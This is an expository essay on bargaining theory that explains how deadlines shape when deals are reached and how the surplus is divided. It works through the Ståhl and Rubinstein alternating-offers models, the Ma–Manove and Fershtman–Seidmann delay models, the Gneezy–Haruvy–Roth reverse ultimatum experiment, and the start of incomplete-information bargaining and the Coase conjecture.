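# Deadlines and the Timing of Demands in Bargaining

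## The basic bargaining model and the puzzle of last-minute deals

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. A union and an employer negotiate a wage, two companies negotiate the terms of a merger, and a plaintiff and a defendant negotiate a settlement to avoid a trial. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) describes such situations as a mixture of common interest and conflict. Several deals would benefit all the parties, but they rank those deals differently, and none takes effect without everyone's consent.

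Many negotiations have a deadline, such as the expiry of a labour contract, a court date or the lapse of a bank's offer of finance. Bargainers often settle just before it, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. The time left also seems to affect which demands succeed. The same demand may fail in the first week and succeed in the last hour, or the reverse. Explaining either pattern requires some account of how a deadline affects two rational bargainers. Economists usually start with two closely related games, one by Ingolf Ståhl with a fixed last round and one by Ariel Rubinstein without one.

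Before these games existed, many economists doubted that the question of who gets how much had an answer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that the profession long attributed the division to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to the players' psychology. In the early 1950s, John Nash instead modeled bargainers as fully rational, with the division depending only on what they want and how they feel about risk. Ståhl and Rubinstein brought in time. The motive goes back to the economist John Cross, who remarked in 1969 that if the parties did not care when they agreed, they would have no reason to care whether they agreed.

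### One offer and no reply

Suppose Ann and Bob can share a surplus of 1, which is their combined gain from making a deal compared with having no deal. Each person's disagreement payoff, which is what they get if no deal is ever made, is zero. Each cares only about getting as large a share as possible, and each knows this about the other.

Ann proposes a division, and Bob accepts or refuses it. Her proposal is an ultimatum, an offer after which no other can be made, so if Bob refuses, the talks end and he gets nothing. He therefore accepts any positive amount. No positive amount can be Ann's best offer, because Bob would also accept half of it, so she demands everything. Bob loses nothing by accepting, and in equilibrium he does accept. If he refused zero, Ann would have no best offer, because she could always gain by offering a smaller positive amount.

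This outcome is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The last condition rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Bob could announce beforehand that he will refuse anything under one half. If Ann believed him, her best reply would be to offer half, and neither of them would then want to change plans. But if she offered 0.30 and no further offer could follow, he would give up 0.30 by keeping his word. In a game with a definite end, game theorists find the equilibrium by backward induction, solving the last decision first and then moving back one step at a time.

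People do not play the ultimatum game this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the offered share was larger and when more money was at stake. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later analysis of such experiments, most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

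Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this to the assumption about payoffs rather than to a flaw in the backward reasoning. They argue that some proposers prefer a fair split to the whole pie, and that some responders feel insulted by a low offer and would rather get nothing. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how much of the 40% comes from generosity and how much from fear of refusal. The finding matters for deadlines because the last round of any negotiation with a fixed end is an ultimatum game, and what people expect to happen in that round affects all the earlier ones.

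### A fixed last round

Now suppose Bob can make a counteroffer. If he refuses Ann's proposal, he makes his own in a second round, and the game ends when Ann accepts or refuses it. Suppose also that neither of them loses anything by waiting. Bob can then get everything in the second round by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so he accepts nothing less in the first. As Osborne and Rubinstein show, when players lose nothing by waiting, the one who makes the last offer gets the whole surplus however long the game is, since that player can refuse every earlier proposal and wait.

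Delay usually makes a deal worth less to the bargainers, because interest accrues, a factory stands idle, or people would rather have their money now. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a round later. With δ = 0.9, a bargainer is indifferent between 0.90 now and 1.00 next round.

In the two-round game, Bob can still take the whole surplus in round two, but in round one that is worth only δ to him. This is his continuation value, what he expects to get if he refuses the current offer. It determines his reservation value, the least he will accept now. If he cares only about money, the two are equal, so Ann offers him exactly δ and keeps 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9, she keeps a tenth of the surplus. The ultimatum experiments suggest that real people's reservation values are often higher than their continuation values.

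Ståhl studied the general case, most fully in his 1972 book *Bargaining theory*, which applied the method to mergers, market-sharing agreements and wage talks. Binmore and colleagues credit him as the first to investigate the alternating-offers procedure. The rules are the same as in the two-round game, except that there are T rounds. Ann proposes in odd-numbered rounds and Bob in even-numbered ones. If round T ends without agreement, both get nothing.

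The solution takes one line of algebra, repeated. Write s(n) for the share that the current proposer gets when n rounds are left, counting the present one. With one round left the proposer holds an ultimatum, so s(1) = 1. With n rounds left, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer with n − 1 rounds left and will get s(n − 1) one round from now, which is worth δs(n − 1) today. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

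s(n) = 1 − δs(n − 1).

Substituting step by step gives s(2) = 1 − δ, then s(3) = 1 − δ + δ², then s(4) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³. The University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)*, a one-page course note, derives an alternating sum of this sort for an odd number of rounds and adds it up. The same summation works for an even number, and a single formula gives the first proposer's share in a game of T rounds, odd or even:

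s(T) = (1 − (−δ)^T)/(1 + δ).

The proposer never gains by asking for so much that the responder refuses. After a refusal, the proposer becomes the responder in the next round and gets only what the other side leaves, one round later. So in equilibrium the responder accepts the first offer, and the game ends in round one whatever T is.

The table below shows the numbers for δ = 0.9. The last column compares what the responder would get by accepting a demand for 60% of the surplus, which is 0.40, with what the responder would get by refusing.

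| Rounds left | Proposer's equilibrium share | Responder's continuation value | Demand for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | passes |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | fails |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | passes |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.82 | fails |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | passes |
| Very many | 0.53 | 0.47 | fails |

The same players will agree on a demand that leaves the responder 0.40 when one, three or five rounds are left, but not when two or four are left. With two rounds left, a responder who refuses gets to make the final take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is worth more than 0.40. With three rounds left, a responder who refuses has to propose with two rounds left, which is a weak position, so 0.40 is a very good offer. An observer who didn't know how many rounds were left might attribute these changes to mood.

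The proposer's share alternates above and below 0.53, by less the more rounds remain. It is 0.47 above with one round left, 0.43 below with two, then 0.38 above, 0.35 below and 0.31 above. Each additional round multiplies the gap by δ and flips its sign, because the advantage of making the last offer is discounted once more. With 18 or more rounds left, a demand for 60% always fails. A demand for half, which also alternates between passing and failing near the deadline, always passes with 29 or more rounds left.

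"Far" here refers to lost value more than to the number of offers. If each round is split into ten shorter ones, T rises tenfold, but δ moves closer to 1 and δ^T stays the same. If waiting until the deadline would destroy only 5% of the surplus and offers alternate quickly, the formula gives the last proposer about 97.5%. A deadline weeks away can therefore largely determine the split if little surplus is lost in the meantime.

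The last proposer's advantage fades as the deadline gets further away only because the parties discount later payoffs. *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare chapter on negotiation, shows this with a lawsuit. The two sides alternate settlement offers until a court date, pay their lawyers a flat fee for each day of talks, and face a much larger bill if they go to trial. Suppose the expected award is 100, each side's trial cost is 20 and each side's daily fee is 1. If the defendant makes the last offer before trial, the plaintiff will accept 80 then, and working backwards, the settlement is 80 or 81 on every earlier day. If the plaintiff makes the last offer, the settlement is 119 or 120. The equal daily fees cancel from one day to the next and never reduce the 40 that the parties save by settling, so the last proposer's advantage does not fade even if the trial is a year away.

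The odd-even swing also comes partly from the fixed schedule of who makes each offer. Suppose instead that a coin toss at the start of each round decides who makes the offer, a version solved in an exercise in the MIT OpenCourseWare chapter. In the last round the winner of the toss takes everything, so before the toss each side expects one half. One round earlier, the responder therefore holds out for δ/2, or 0.45 when δ = 0.9, and the proposer keeps 0.55. Each side again expects one half before that toss, so the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A demand for 60% therefore fails in every round except the last. This looks more like the common experience of hard demands working at the end, and the only added assumption is uncertainty about whose turn it will be.

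If a proposer in the last round can get only 0.60, as the average ultimatum offer in the experiments implies, and players reason as before in earlier rounds, then the proposer's shares from the last round backwards are 0.60, 0.46, 0.59, 0.47 and 0.57. The shares still rise and fall in the same rounds, but by much less. This calculation is rough, since people who dislike unfair offers in the last round presumably dislike them earlier too, but it is a reason not to read the 1.00 and 0.10 in the table as forecasts.

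The discussion so far assumes that the surplus is lost at the deadline, but often the deadline triggers a procedure that affects the outcome. In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz considers an arbitrator who must pick one of the two sides' offers, a method used in the United States for public-sector pay disputes and baseball salaries. His arbitrator chooses the offer with the higher product of the two payoffs, which in the simple case of dividing 1 means the offer closer to an even split. Suppose Ann opens by demanding 0.80. Bob can reply with an offer that leaves her only 0.20. The two offers are equally far from an even split, and ties in the model go to the later offer, so the arbitrator would choose Bob's. Ann does best to ask for 1/(1 + δ), or 0.53, which Bob accepts. This holds however short the deadline is. If the surplus were lost at the deadline instead, a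 short deadline would give most of it to one side.

### No last round

The 0.53 at the bottom of the table is also the solution to a different game. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, kept the alternating offers and the discounting but removed the last round, so Ann and Bob can refuse each other's offers forever, in which case both get nothing. Without a last round, backward induction has no starting point. But unlike in Ståhl's game, every round in which Ann proposes begins a game identical to the original, and the games that begin with Bob proposing are also identical to one another.

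This makes a solution easy to guess. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps, the same in every round. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and keeps x a round later, which is worth δx today, so the proposer must offer δx. Then x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). These strategies form an equilibrium. If Ann asks for more than x, Bob refuses and she gets δx from him next round, worth only δ²x to her now. If she asks for less, she gets less. Bob gets the same from accepting an offer of δx as from refusing it.

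Showing that no other equilibrium exists is harder. Rubinstein's proof is difficult because it covers a wide class of preferences, as Rasmusen (2001) remarks in a reading note on the paper. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, found a much shorter argument, which goes as follows for two equally patient players.

Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. (Strictly these are upper and lower bounds, which equilibria might only approach.)

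1. A responder who refuses gets at most M in the next round, worth δM now, and so accepts anything above δM. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − δM, which means m ≥ 1 − δM.
2. A responder who refuses gets at least m in the next round, worth δm now, and so never accepts less. A proposer whose offer succeeds keeps at most 1 − δm. A proposer whose offer fails does worse still, with at most δ(1 − m). Hence M ≤ 1 − δm.
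3. Put the first inequality into the second: M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM). Solving for M gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). The first inequality then gives m ≥ 1 − δ/(1 + δ) = 1/(1 + δ).

The smallest share the proposer can get in equilibrium cannot exceed the largest, so both equal 1/(1 + δ) and the division is unique. The proposer also makes a first offer that the other side accepts immediately, since a refusal would leave the proposer with less.

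If the players differ in patience, with discount factors δ₁ for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). This share is 0.71 when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, and 0.36 when the two values are swapped. In this example, the more patient player gets the larger share even when the other player proposes first. When the players are equally patient, the first proposer has a small advantage, which disappears as rounds get shorter and the split approaches one half each.

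Bob gets a share of the surplus in this game only because he can make counter-offers. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if Ann makes every offer and the players discount the future, she takes the whole surplus. This holds with or without a last round, even if she is far more impatient than Bob.

As T grows, the shares in Ståhl's fixed-end game converge on 1/(1 + δ), as in Rubinstein's endless game. Binmore and colleagues report more generally that when the endless game has a unique equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of games with a deadline converge on it as the deadline moves later. A deadline therefore affects the division to the extent that it is close enough for the last offer to be worth something. When the deadline is further away, people divide the surplus as if there were none.

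### Fear of breakdown instead of impatience

Many negotiators who are not especially impatient still worry that the talks will collapse. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared a game in which the players are impatient with one in which they do not mind waiting but every refusal carries a probability p that the talks end for good. A rival may take the opportunity or, as Muthoo (2009) suggests in *Risk of Breakdown*, one of the players may unpredictably get fed up and walk out.

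A responder who refuses will get the proposer's share next round with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so for players who care only about the average amount they receive, 1 − p takes the place of δ. The first proposer gets 1/(2 − p). A 10% risk of collapse after each refusal gives 0.53, the same as a discount factor of 0.9, and the responder again accepts the first offer. This risk differs from a fixed deadline because p stays the same. The talks in round 50 are no nearer to their end than they were in round 1, and a demand that fails today would fail tomorrow as well.

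What each player would get if the talks collapsed now affects the division directly. Suppose Ann and Bob have 1 to share, and collapse would leave Bob with 0.30 and Ann with nothing. The surplus from agreement is then 0.70. When p is small, each player gets half of this surplus plus what they would get from collapse, so Ann ends up with 0.35 and Bob with 0.65.

An outside option is an alternative that a party can leave the talks to take. In the alternating-offers game, it changes the outcome only if it is better than what that party would get by staying. In the version that Binmore and colleagues describe in their 1989 survey, a player may leave just after refusing an offer. With δ = 0.9, Bob gets 0.47 by bargaining, so an option worth 0.30 adds nothing to his share because Ann knows he would not take it. An option worth 0.60 raises his share to exactly 0.60. If players can instead leave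 just after the other side has refused their offer, the game has several equilibria, and in some of them a player can successfully threaten that an offer is final.

### The puzzle

In both games Bob accepts Ann's first offer. The reasoning is that any deal they might reach in round five would be worth more to both of them if they signed it now, and since each knows everything about the other, they can both see that. Osborne (2018), in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, gives this as the usual intuition but warns that it is not a proof.

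A deadline could affect the date of a deal, the chance of reaching one, and the division. In Ståhl's game, a fixed last round affects only the division. With δ = 0.9, shortening the game from five rounds to four cuts Ann's share from 0.84 to 0.18, but the players still always agree in round one. The model can explain much about why a deadline helps one side and hurts the other, but it does not produce the deadline effect, in which deals cluster just before the deadline.

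Real bargainers often wait, many until the deadline is close, and some wait too long and get nothing. So the theory of the two games conflicts with experience on when deals are made and how likely they are, even where it may be roughly right about which way the division moves. Binmore and colleagues regarded explaining delay as a central goal of later bargaining theory, and wrote in 1989 that researchers had learned much in pursuing it but that an explanation remained elusive.

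Delay is possible even when players have complete information. If each round costs both players the same small, fixed amount, Rubinstein's game has many equilibria, and in some of them players refuse one or more offers before they settle. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* reaches a similar result for bargainers whose income during the dispute depends on how they treat each other, as in a labour conflict. In Vidal-Puga's (2005) *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, a breakdown makes the last offer final, and the responder can still accept or reject it. With δ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of breakdown after each refusal, both players keep demanding everything until a breakdown turns one of their demands into an ultimatum.

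These models are exceptions, and Vidal-Puga's is close to how some people haggle. But none of them has a fixed end date, so they cannot explain why agreements bunch just before one. Removing discounting does not help much either. With a fixed end date and no discounting, the last proposer gets everything, but both players do equally well whether they agree in round one or round T, so the theory does not predict when they will agree.

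Most explanations of last-minute agreement therefore change some other assumption. A bargainer may hold back a demand until the other side has no time left to counter it, which turns the demand into an ultimatum. A seller who does not know how much the buyer would pay may start high and lower the price after each refusal, so that some buyers settle only at the end. Some negotiators may be committed types, who never accept less than a fixed demand, and others may then gain by imitating them until time runs short. Or both sides may be so optimistic about the final round that the shares they expect add up to more than the surplus, and no early offer can satisfy them both.

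## Waiting in order to make the last offer

In Ståhl's game a fixed schedule sets who makes the final offer, but most negotiators have no such schedule. If Ann can stay silent until just before the deadline and then name her terms, Bob faces an ultimatum. Bob can anticipate this and has the same reason to stay silent, so both may stall even though they want a deal.

In the simplest version of this idea, Ann can wait as long as she likes when it is her turn to make an offer, and she loses nothing by waiting. She would make her offer at the last instant and take the whole surplus, and the talks would never fail. Two articles from 1993 reach more believable results. In one, bargainers cannot fully control when their offers arrive. In the other, refusing an offer limits what a bargainer can accept later.

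### Offers that take time to arrive

Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, study players who choose when to send an offer but not when it arrives. In their model, time runs continuously up to a fixed deadline, and a player may hold back an offer for strategic reasons. Once sent, the offer reaches the other side after a random delay, with every length in a given range equally likely.

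In a symmetric Markov-perfect equilibrium, both players follow the same strategy, which depends only on the present situation, such as the time left, and not on how they reached it. The game has essentially one such equilibrium. In it, the players hold back at first, then make and refuse offers, and either settle late or miss the deadline. On average they divide the surplus almost evenly.

A simplified game with the same features illustrates why, though its figures are not Ma and Manove's. Ann and Bob have 1 to share. They lose nothing by waiting, but get nothing if the deadline passes without a deal. Ann has the floor, so only she can make the next offer. Her offer will take between zero and one minute to reach Bob, who can then accept it or refuse and take the floor himself.

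Start half a minute before the deadline. An offer that Ann sends now has a one-half chance of arriving in time. If it arrives at once, Bob still has half a minute for a counteroffer, so to be sure of his consent she must offer him what the floor is worth at that moment. Write V(r) for the value of having the floor with r minutes left. Ann offers V(r) and keeps the rest, but only if the offer arrives, so

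V(r) = r(1 − V(r)), which gives V(r) = r/(1 + r).

With half a minute left, the floor is worth one third.

When more time remains, Ann accepts some risk that Bob will refuse. A higher offer would persuade him even if it reached him early, but she would then have to give him the higher amount however late it arrived. Her offer rises with the time remaining only until r²(1 + r) = 1, about 0.75 minutes before the deadline. With between 0.75 minutes and a minute left, she offers 0.43, and Bob refuses if the offer reaches him with more than 0.75 minutes to go.

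Ann says nothing while more than a minute remains. An offer sent exactly a minute before the deadline is certain to arrive, so sending it sooner would only give Bob more time to reply.

| Minutes left when Ann has the floor | Ann expects | Bob expects | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 25% |
| 1 or more | 0.52 | 0.44 | 3.5% |

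So Ann stays silent until the last minute. About a quarter of the time her offer reaches Bob too early and he refuses it. His own offer may then arrive after the deadline, and they lose a deal that both of them wanted. The random delay also removes most of the last mover's advantage. Ann would get everything if she could time her offer exactly, but here she gets only 0.52, because an ultimatum sent too late for Bob to reply would probably miss the deadline too.

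In *Bargaining Experiments with Deadlines and Random Delays*, Sterbenz and Phillips (2001) had people bargain with random delays and a three-minute clock. The first mover did better, as Ann does here. But agreements were spread more evenly over time than in a control group without delays, which counts against the predicted rush at the end. The test does not fully match Ann's case, because the clock started only when the first offer went out, so the first mover could not use up time by staying silent.

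### Refusals that bind

In *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993), delay occurs even though timing is not random. A player who refuses an offer can never later accept a worse one. For example, a union official who turned down a 4% raise in March would struggle to explain to the members why she took 3% in June.

*Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) justifies the rule in this way and analyzes a version that is easy to solve. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price between 0 and 1, and only the seller's refusals are binding. The buyer makes every offer until the last round, when a fair lottery decides who makes the final ultimatum.

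If refusals do not bind, the lottery works like the coin toss in Ståhl's game. With δ = 0.9, the seller then accepts 0.45 one round before the end, and the buyer keeps 0.55.

If refusals bind and the seller refuses the same offer of 0.45, the buyer must pay at least 0.45 if she wins the lottery, rather than getting the good for nothing. The seller now expects (1 + 0.45)/2, or 0.725, in the last round, which is worth 0.65 to him today, so he refuses. A higher offer also raises what he can expect from refusing. The lowest price he will accept, x, therefore satisfies x = δ(1 + x)/2, which gives x = δ/(2 − δ), or 0.82. The buyer would keep only 0.18 at that price. If she instead offers nothing and waits for the lottery, she expects 0.50 next round, worth 0.45 today, so she makes no serious offer.

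The same comparison works further from the deadline. Let D = δ^n be the value today of one unit received in the last round, n rounds away. The buyer can keep at most 2(1 − D)/(2 − D) by settling now, and she can secure D/2 by making worthless offers until the end. Waiting is better for her whenever D is above 3 − √5, or about 0.76. In this version, the parties are therefore certain to delay until the last round if the wait destroys less than about 24% of the surplus. When δ = 0.9, the argument applies only to the two rounds before the last one. A ten-round wait requires a δ of at least about 0.974. Fershtman and Seidmann's own result also requires a common discount factor close enough to one.

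The seller gains nothing from being unable to back down. With ten rounds to wait and δ = 0.98, he gets 0.41 whether or not refusals bind. When they do not, the two agree immediately and the buyer gets 0.59. Binding refusals delay the deal until the end, which reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.18, to 0.41. Unlike Ma and Manove's players, these two never miss the deadline, so binding refusals do not affect the chance of a deal.

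If refusals bind both sides, making a serious offer is risky for both. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2006), in *Bargaining with Commitment Under an Uncertain Deadline*, show that each player's expected payoff in the final round is 1 plus the best offer he has refused, minus the best offer the other has refused, all divided by 2. An offer of 0.20 that is refused therefore lowers the expected payoff of the player who made it by 0.10.

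In their 2002 paper, Calabuig and colleagues let the seller accept less than an offer he has already refused, by up to a fraction ε of that offer, at a cost of λ for each unit he gives up. Delay requires refusals to bind firmly enough that ε is less than 1/(1 + λ). If ε is above that level, a buyer with the final ultimatum can push the price down until it barely covers the seller's cost of backing down. The seller's earlier refusals then no longer help him, and the two settle at once. Since λ is at most 1 in the model, the condition always holds when ε is less than one half.

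The commitment also has to last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can commit to a minimum share at the start of each round, at a small cost, but these commitments lapse when the round ends. Under these rules, the players agree immediately, and the responder gets the larger share.

The deadline also matters. If Fershtman and Seidmann's game could go on forever, it would have an equilibrium in which the players immediately agree on Rubinstein's division. A small chance after each refusal that a deadline will appear is enough to prevent this immediate agreement. Calabuig and colleagues' 2006 paper shows that, for any given number of rounds, sufficiently patient players will then go that long without a deal unless the deadline appears.

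Yu (2018), in *Bargaining and contribution games with deadlines*, assumes that a proposer also cannot make a worse offer than before, and adds uncertainty to the bargaining procedure. Deals then come in either the first stage or the last, so binding refusals do not always delay agreement until the deadline.

### The reverse ultimatum game

An ordinary ultimatum game is a poor laboratory test of this reasoning because the proposer is predicted to get everything with or without a deadline. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, therefore designed a game in which a deadline is predicted to move the outcome from one extreme to the other.

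A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens, worth five cents each. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer may make another offer, but it must be higher and leave both players something. The proposer may end the talks at any time, and then both get nothing. The responder can press "accept" or "reject", or can wait for a better offer while keeping the right to take the current one.

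With no deadline, a responder who cares only about money should end up with 24 tokens. After any refusal, the proposer can either stop and earn nothing or raise the offer and eventually earn at least one token. The responder knows this and refuses everything below 24. With a deadline, the proposer can stay silent until there is time for only one offer. The responder should then accept a single token.

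The experiment had 96 participants, most of them undergraduates in the Boston area. Each kept the same role for 25 games and played with randomly chosen partners. Some had no deadline, some had three minutes and some had one minute. Everyone saw a running clock, so the clock itself could not explain a difference. Another 63 people played games with two responders. The proposer could give up on the first responder, who then got nothing, and start again with a low offer to the second. Without a deadline, the first responder should get 23 tokens, the most the rules allowed the proposer to offer that person.

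The last column below shows the proposer's average take over all games, counting a game without a deal as zero, so it reflects both the size of the deals and their frequency.

| Condition | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Deals | Proposer's take per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.34 | 262 of 300 | 10.2 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.48 | 359 of 450 | 10.8 |
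| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.52 | 351 of 450 | 11.3 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.60 | 298 of 300 | 14.3 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.45 | 224 of 225 | 16.5 |

The deadline moved the division in the predicted direction, but by two or three tokens instead of 23. It also made deals less likely when there was only one responder. Failures rose from 13% of games to 20% with three minutes and 22% with one minute.

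Those failures offset most of the proposers' gain. With a three-minute limit, proposers kept 1.86 tokens more in each successful deal than they did with no deadline, but only 0.6 more per game. With a one-minute limit, they kept 2.82 more per deal but only 1.1 more per game. Responders lost much more than proposers gained. Their average take fell from 11.7 tokens per game with no deadline to 9.2 with three minutes and 8.2 with one.

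The timing of deals fits the theory better than their size does. In the one-minute games, 87.5% of agreements came with less than ten seconds left. In the three-minute games, 75.6% came with less than twenty seconds left. People did not need that long to reach a deal. In games without a deadline, 42% of agreements came in the first 40 seconds. The proposers caused the delay, since responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer.

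Still, many proposers made offers long before the deadline, and many responders accepted them, although in theory the responder should refuse every early offer because the next one has to be higher. The experiment shows that many people who control the final offer will wait to use it. Because only one side could make offers, it doesn't show two people competing to make the last offer, as Ma and Manove's players do.

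### Why the last mover cannot take everything

A last mover who asks for more gets a larger share if there is a deal, but makes a deal less likely. In the three-minute games, proposers got 16% more from each deal than they did without a deadline, but made 9% fewer deals. If responders had cared only about money, proposers would have made about as many deals as they did without a deadline, however much they demanded.

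The games without a deadline show how people judged this risk. No proposer walked away after a responder refused an offer below 12 tokens. Refusing 12 ended the talks in 4 of 166 cases, and refusing 13 ended them in 25 of 128. A responder who refused 13 in the hope of getting 14 could therefore expect only about 11.3 tokens, and 13 was the most common agreement.

A proposer who walks away after offering 13 gives up at least one guaranteed token, which a selfish person would not do. Proposers' offers of 13 ended this way 25 times, and in 11 of those cases the offer was the first and only one in the game. These proposers seem to have made an offer they thought fair and refused to improve it. A sense of fairness therefore limited the responders in games without a deadline, much as it limits proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game.

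A deadline makes it harder to tell why talks failed. Time ran out much more often in the one-minute games than in the three-minute games, and Gneezy and colleagues point out that the cause could be the proposer's choice, the responder's choice or a slow reaction by either. Failures cost one-minute proposers about 3.2 tokens per game, against 1.5 for proposers without a deadline, so the extra loss cannot be attributed to greedy demands alone. Some of it may come from waiting too long, which is the danger in Ma and Manove's model.

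The games with two responders suggest that responders refuse far less when they can be replaced. Gneezy and colleagues had thought that a second responder might either weaken everyone's concern for fairness or strengthen the proposer through competition. In games without a deadline, less concern for fairness would help the responders, since in theory they get nearly everything. Competition clearly had the stronger effect, as proposers kept more than half the tokens even without a deadline, and failures almost disappeared. With a deadline, the average accepted offer fell to 7.07 tokens in the last five games, so proposers were learning to demand more. One-responder games showed no such trend.

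The stakes were only $1.25 per game, and the earlier review of ultimatum experiments found that people refused offers less often when more money was at stake. A last mover in a large commercial deal may therefore keep more of the gain than these proposers did. Even so, the pattern suggests that a late ultimatum is most useful against someone who is easy to replace.

Some refusals have nothing to do with fairness. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* shows that if a responder cannot observe an ultimatum precisely, he must sometimes refuse it, even when both sides know each other's preferences. If he never refused, the proposer could make the offer slightly worse without his noticing. This may matter for complicated contracts, but not for 13 tokens on a screen, which the responder can see exactly.

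### Delay that both sides can foresee

The usual objection to theories of delay is the reasoning behind immediate agreement in Rubinstein's game. Anyone who knows tomorrow's deal can propose one today that is better for both sides, as the economist Jack Fanning explains in *Jack Fanning*, Brown University's profile of his work on deadlines.

Ann and Bob's game with random delays shows how delay can occur despite this objection. Ann expects 0.52 and Bob 0.44, and they lose the remaining 0.04 because they sometimes miss the deadline. Both can foresee this loss, but neither gains by making an offer that would prevent it. They would both do better by agreeing at the start on 0.54 for Ann and 0.46 for Bob. But if Ann proposes this, Bob can refuse and take the floor, which is worth 0.52 to him. She would have to offer him 0.52 and keep 0.48, which is less than she expects from staying silent.

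Fershtman and Seidmann's players face a similar difficulty, because a player who refuses an offer cannot later accept less. Proposers in the reverse ultimatum game do too, because they can never go below an offer they have made. The argument for immediate agreement assumes that a failed offer only causes delay. If it also strengthens the person who refused it, both sides have a reason to wait when they foresee this.

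If this is why people delay, they should settle sooner when they can explore terms without making an offer. A union official might tell a mediator privately which terms she would accept, and her members would never learn which she had turned down. Neither 1993 model lets bargainers explore terms this way.

These explanations work best when the parties lose little by waiting. Ann and Bob lose nothing apart from the small risk of missing the deadline, and the buyer in the binding-refusal game is certain to wait only if doing so destroys less than about a quarter of the surplus. The explanations could fit a merger timetable, but they are much weaker for a long strike in which both sides lose heavily every week.

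Wittbrodt (2025), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, questions the assumption of foresight with a model in which the proposer knows when the last round has come but the responder does not. An "absentminded" responder need not have forgotten the date. It could be a committee whose mandate lists what it can accept and does not change as time runs out. Such a committee can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because it would apply the same rule in any other round.

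Wittbrodt's basic game has only two possible deals, one better for each side, and the proposer makes every offer. If both players are patient enough, one of the equilibria involves delay. In it, the proposer keeps asking for her preferred deal, and the responder accepts with the same probability each time. In the last round, she sometimes gives in and offers the deal he prefers. If his preferred deal is worth 60% as much to her as her own, he accepts her first offer 60% of the time. Sometimes he refuses the last offer too, and both get nothing. This happens more often when the responder is more patient.

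Delay is not inevitable in this game, which also has equilibria with immediate agreement. Delay is harder to sustain when the parties can adjust the terms with side payments. Impatient players then settle at once unless their strategies depend on what happened earlier in the talks. The model therefore suits a choice between two fixed policies better than bargaining over a price.

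## Falling demands when the seller does not know the buyer's value

So far, Ann has known what a deal is worth to Bob. Most sellers don't know how much a buyer would pay, and asking doesn't help, since any buyer would name a low figure. But sellers can learn something from refusals. Suppose Ann owns a painting that is worth nothing to her. Bob's value for it, v, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only he knows it. If Ann can make only one offer, a price of p sells with probability 1 − p and earns her p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. She therefore asks for 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average.

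Now let her make a second offer if Bob refuses the first, with δ = 0.9. A refusal tells her that his value is below some cutoff k, so her best final price is k/2. A buyer whose value is exactly k must be indifferent between buying now at price p and waiting for the lower price:

k − p = 0.9(k − k/2), which gives p = 0.55k.

Ann does best with a cutoff of 0.85. She first asks for 0.47 and, if Bob refuses, asks for 0.42. Bob buys in the first round 15% of the time and in the second round 42% of the time. Otherwise, he does not buy.

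Buyers with high values accept first because they lose more by waiting. If Bob's value is 0.90, he gains 0.435 by buying at once, and waiting is worth only 0.429. If his value is 0.80, buying at once is worth 0.335 and waiting is worth 0.339, so he waits. The price cut is the same in both cases, but waiting delays a larger gain when his value is higher. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that when the uninformed side makes the offers, if a buyer is willing to refuse a price, every buyer with a lower value strictly prefers to refuse it. Refusing is therefore a credible sign of a low value, and the seller responds by lowering her price.

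Ann earns 0.233 in this game, less than the 0.25 she could earn with a single offer, because Bob can wait for her second offer.

### The Coase conjecture

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered a monopolist who sells a durable good to many buyers with different values and can cut its price at any time. This problem is mathematically much like selling to one buyer whose value is unknown. Coase argued that the monopolist would have almost no power over the price. According to the Coase conjecture, if there is no deadline and offers come in very quick succession, the price falls at once to about the most that the lowest-value buyer would pay.

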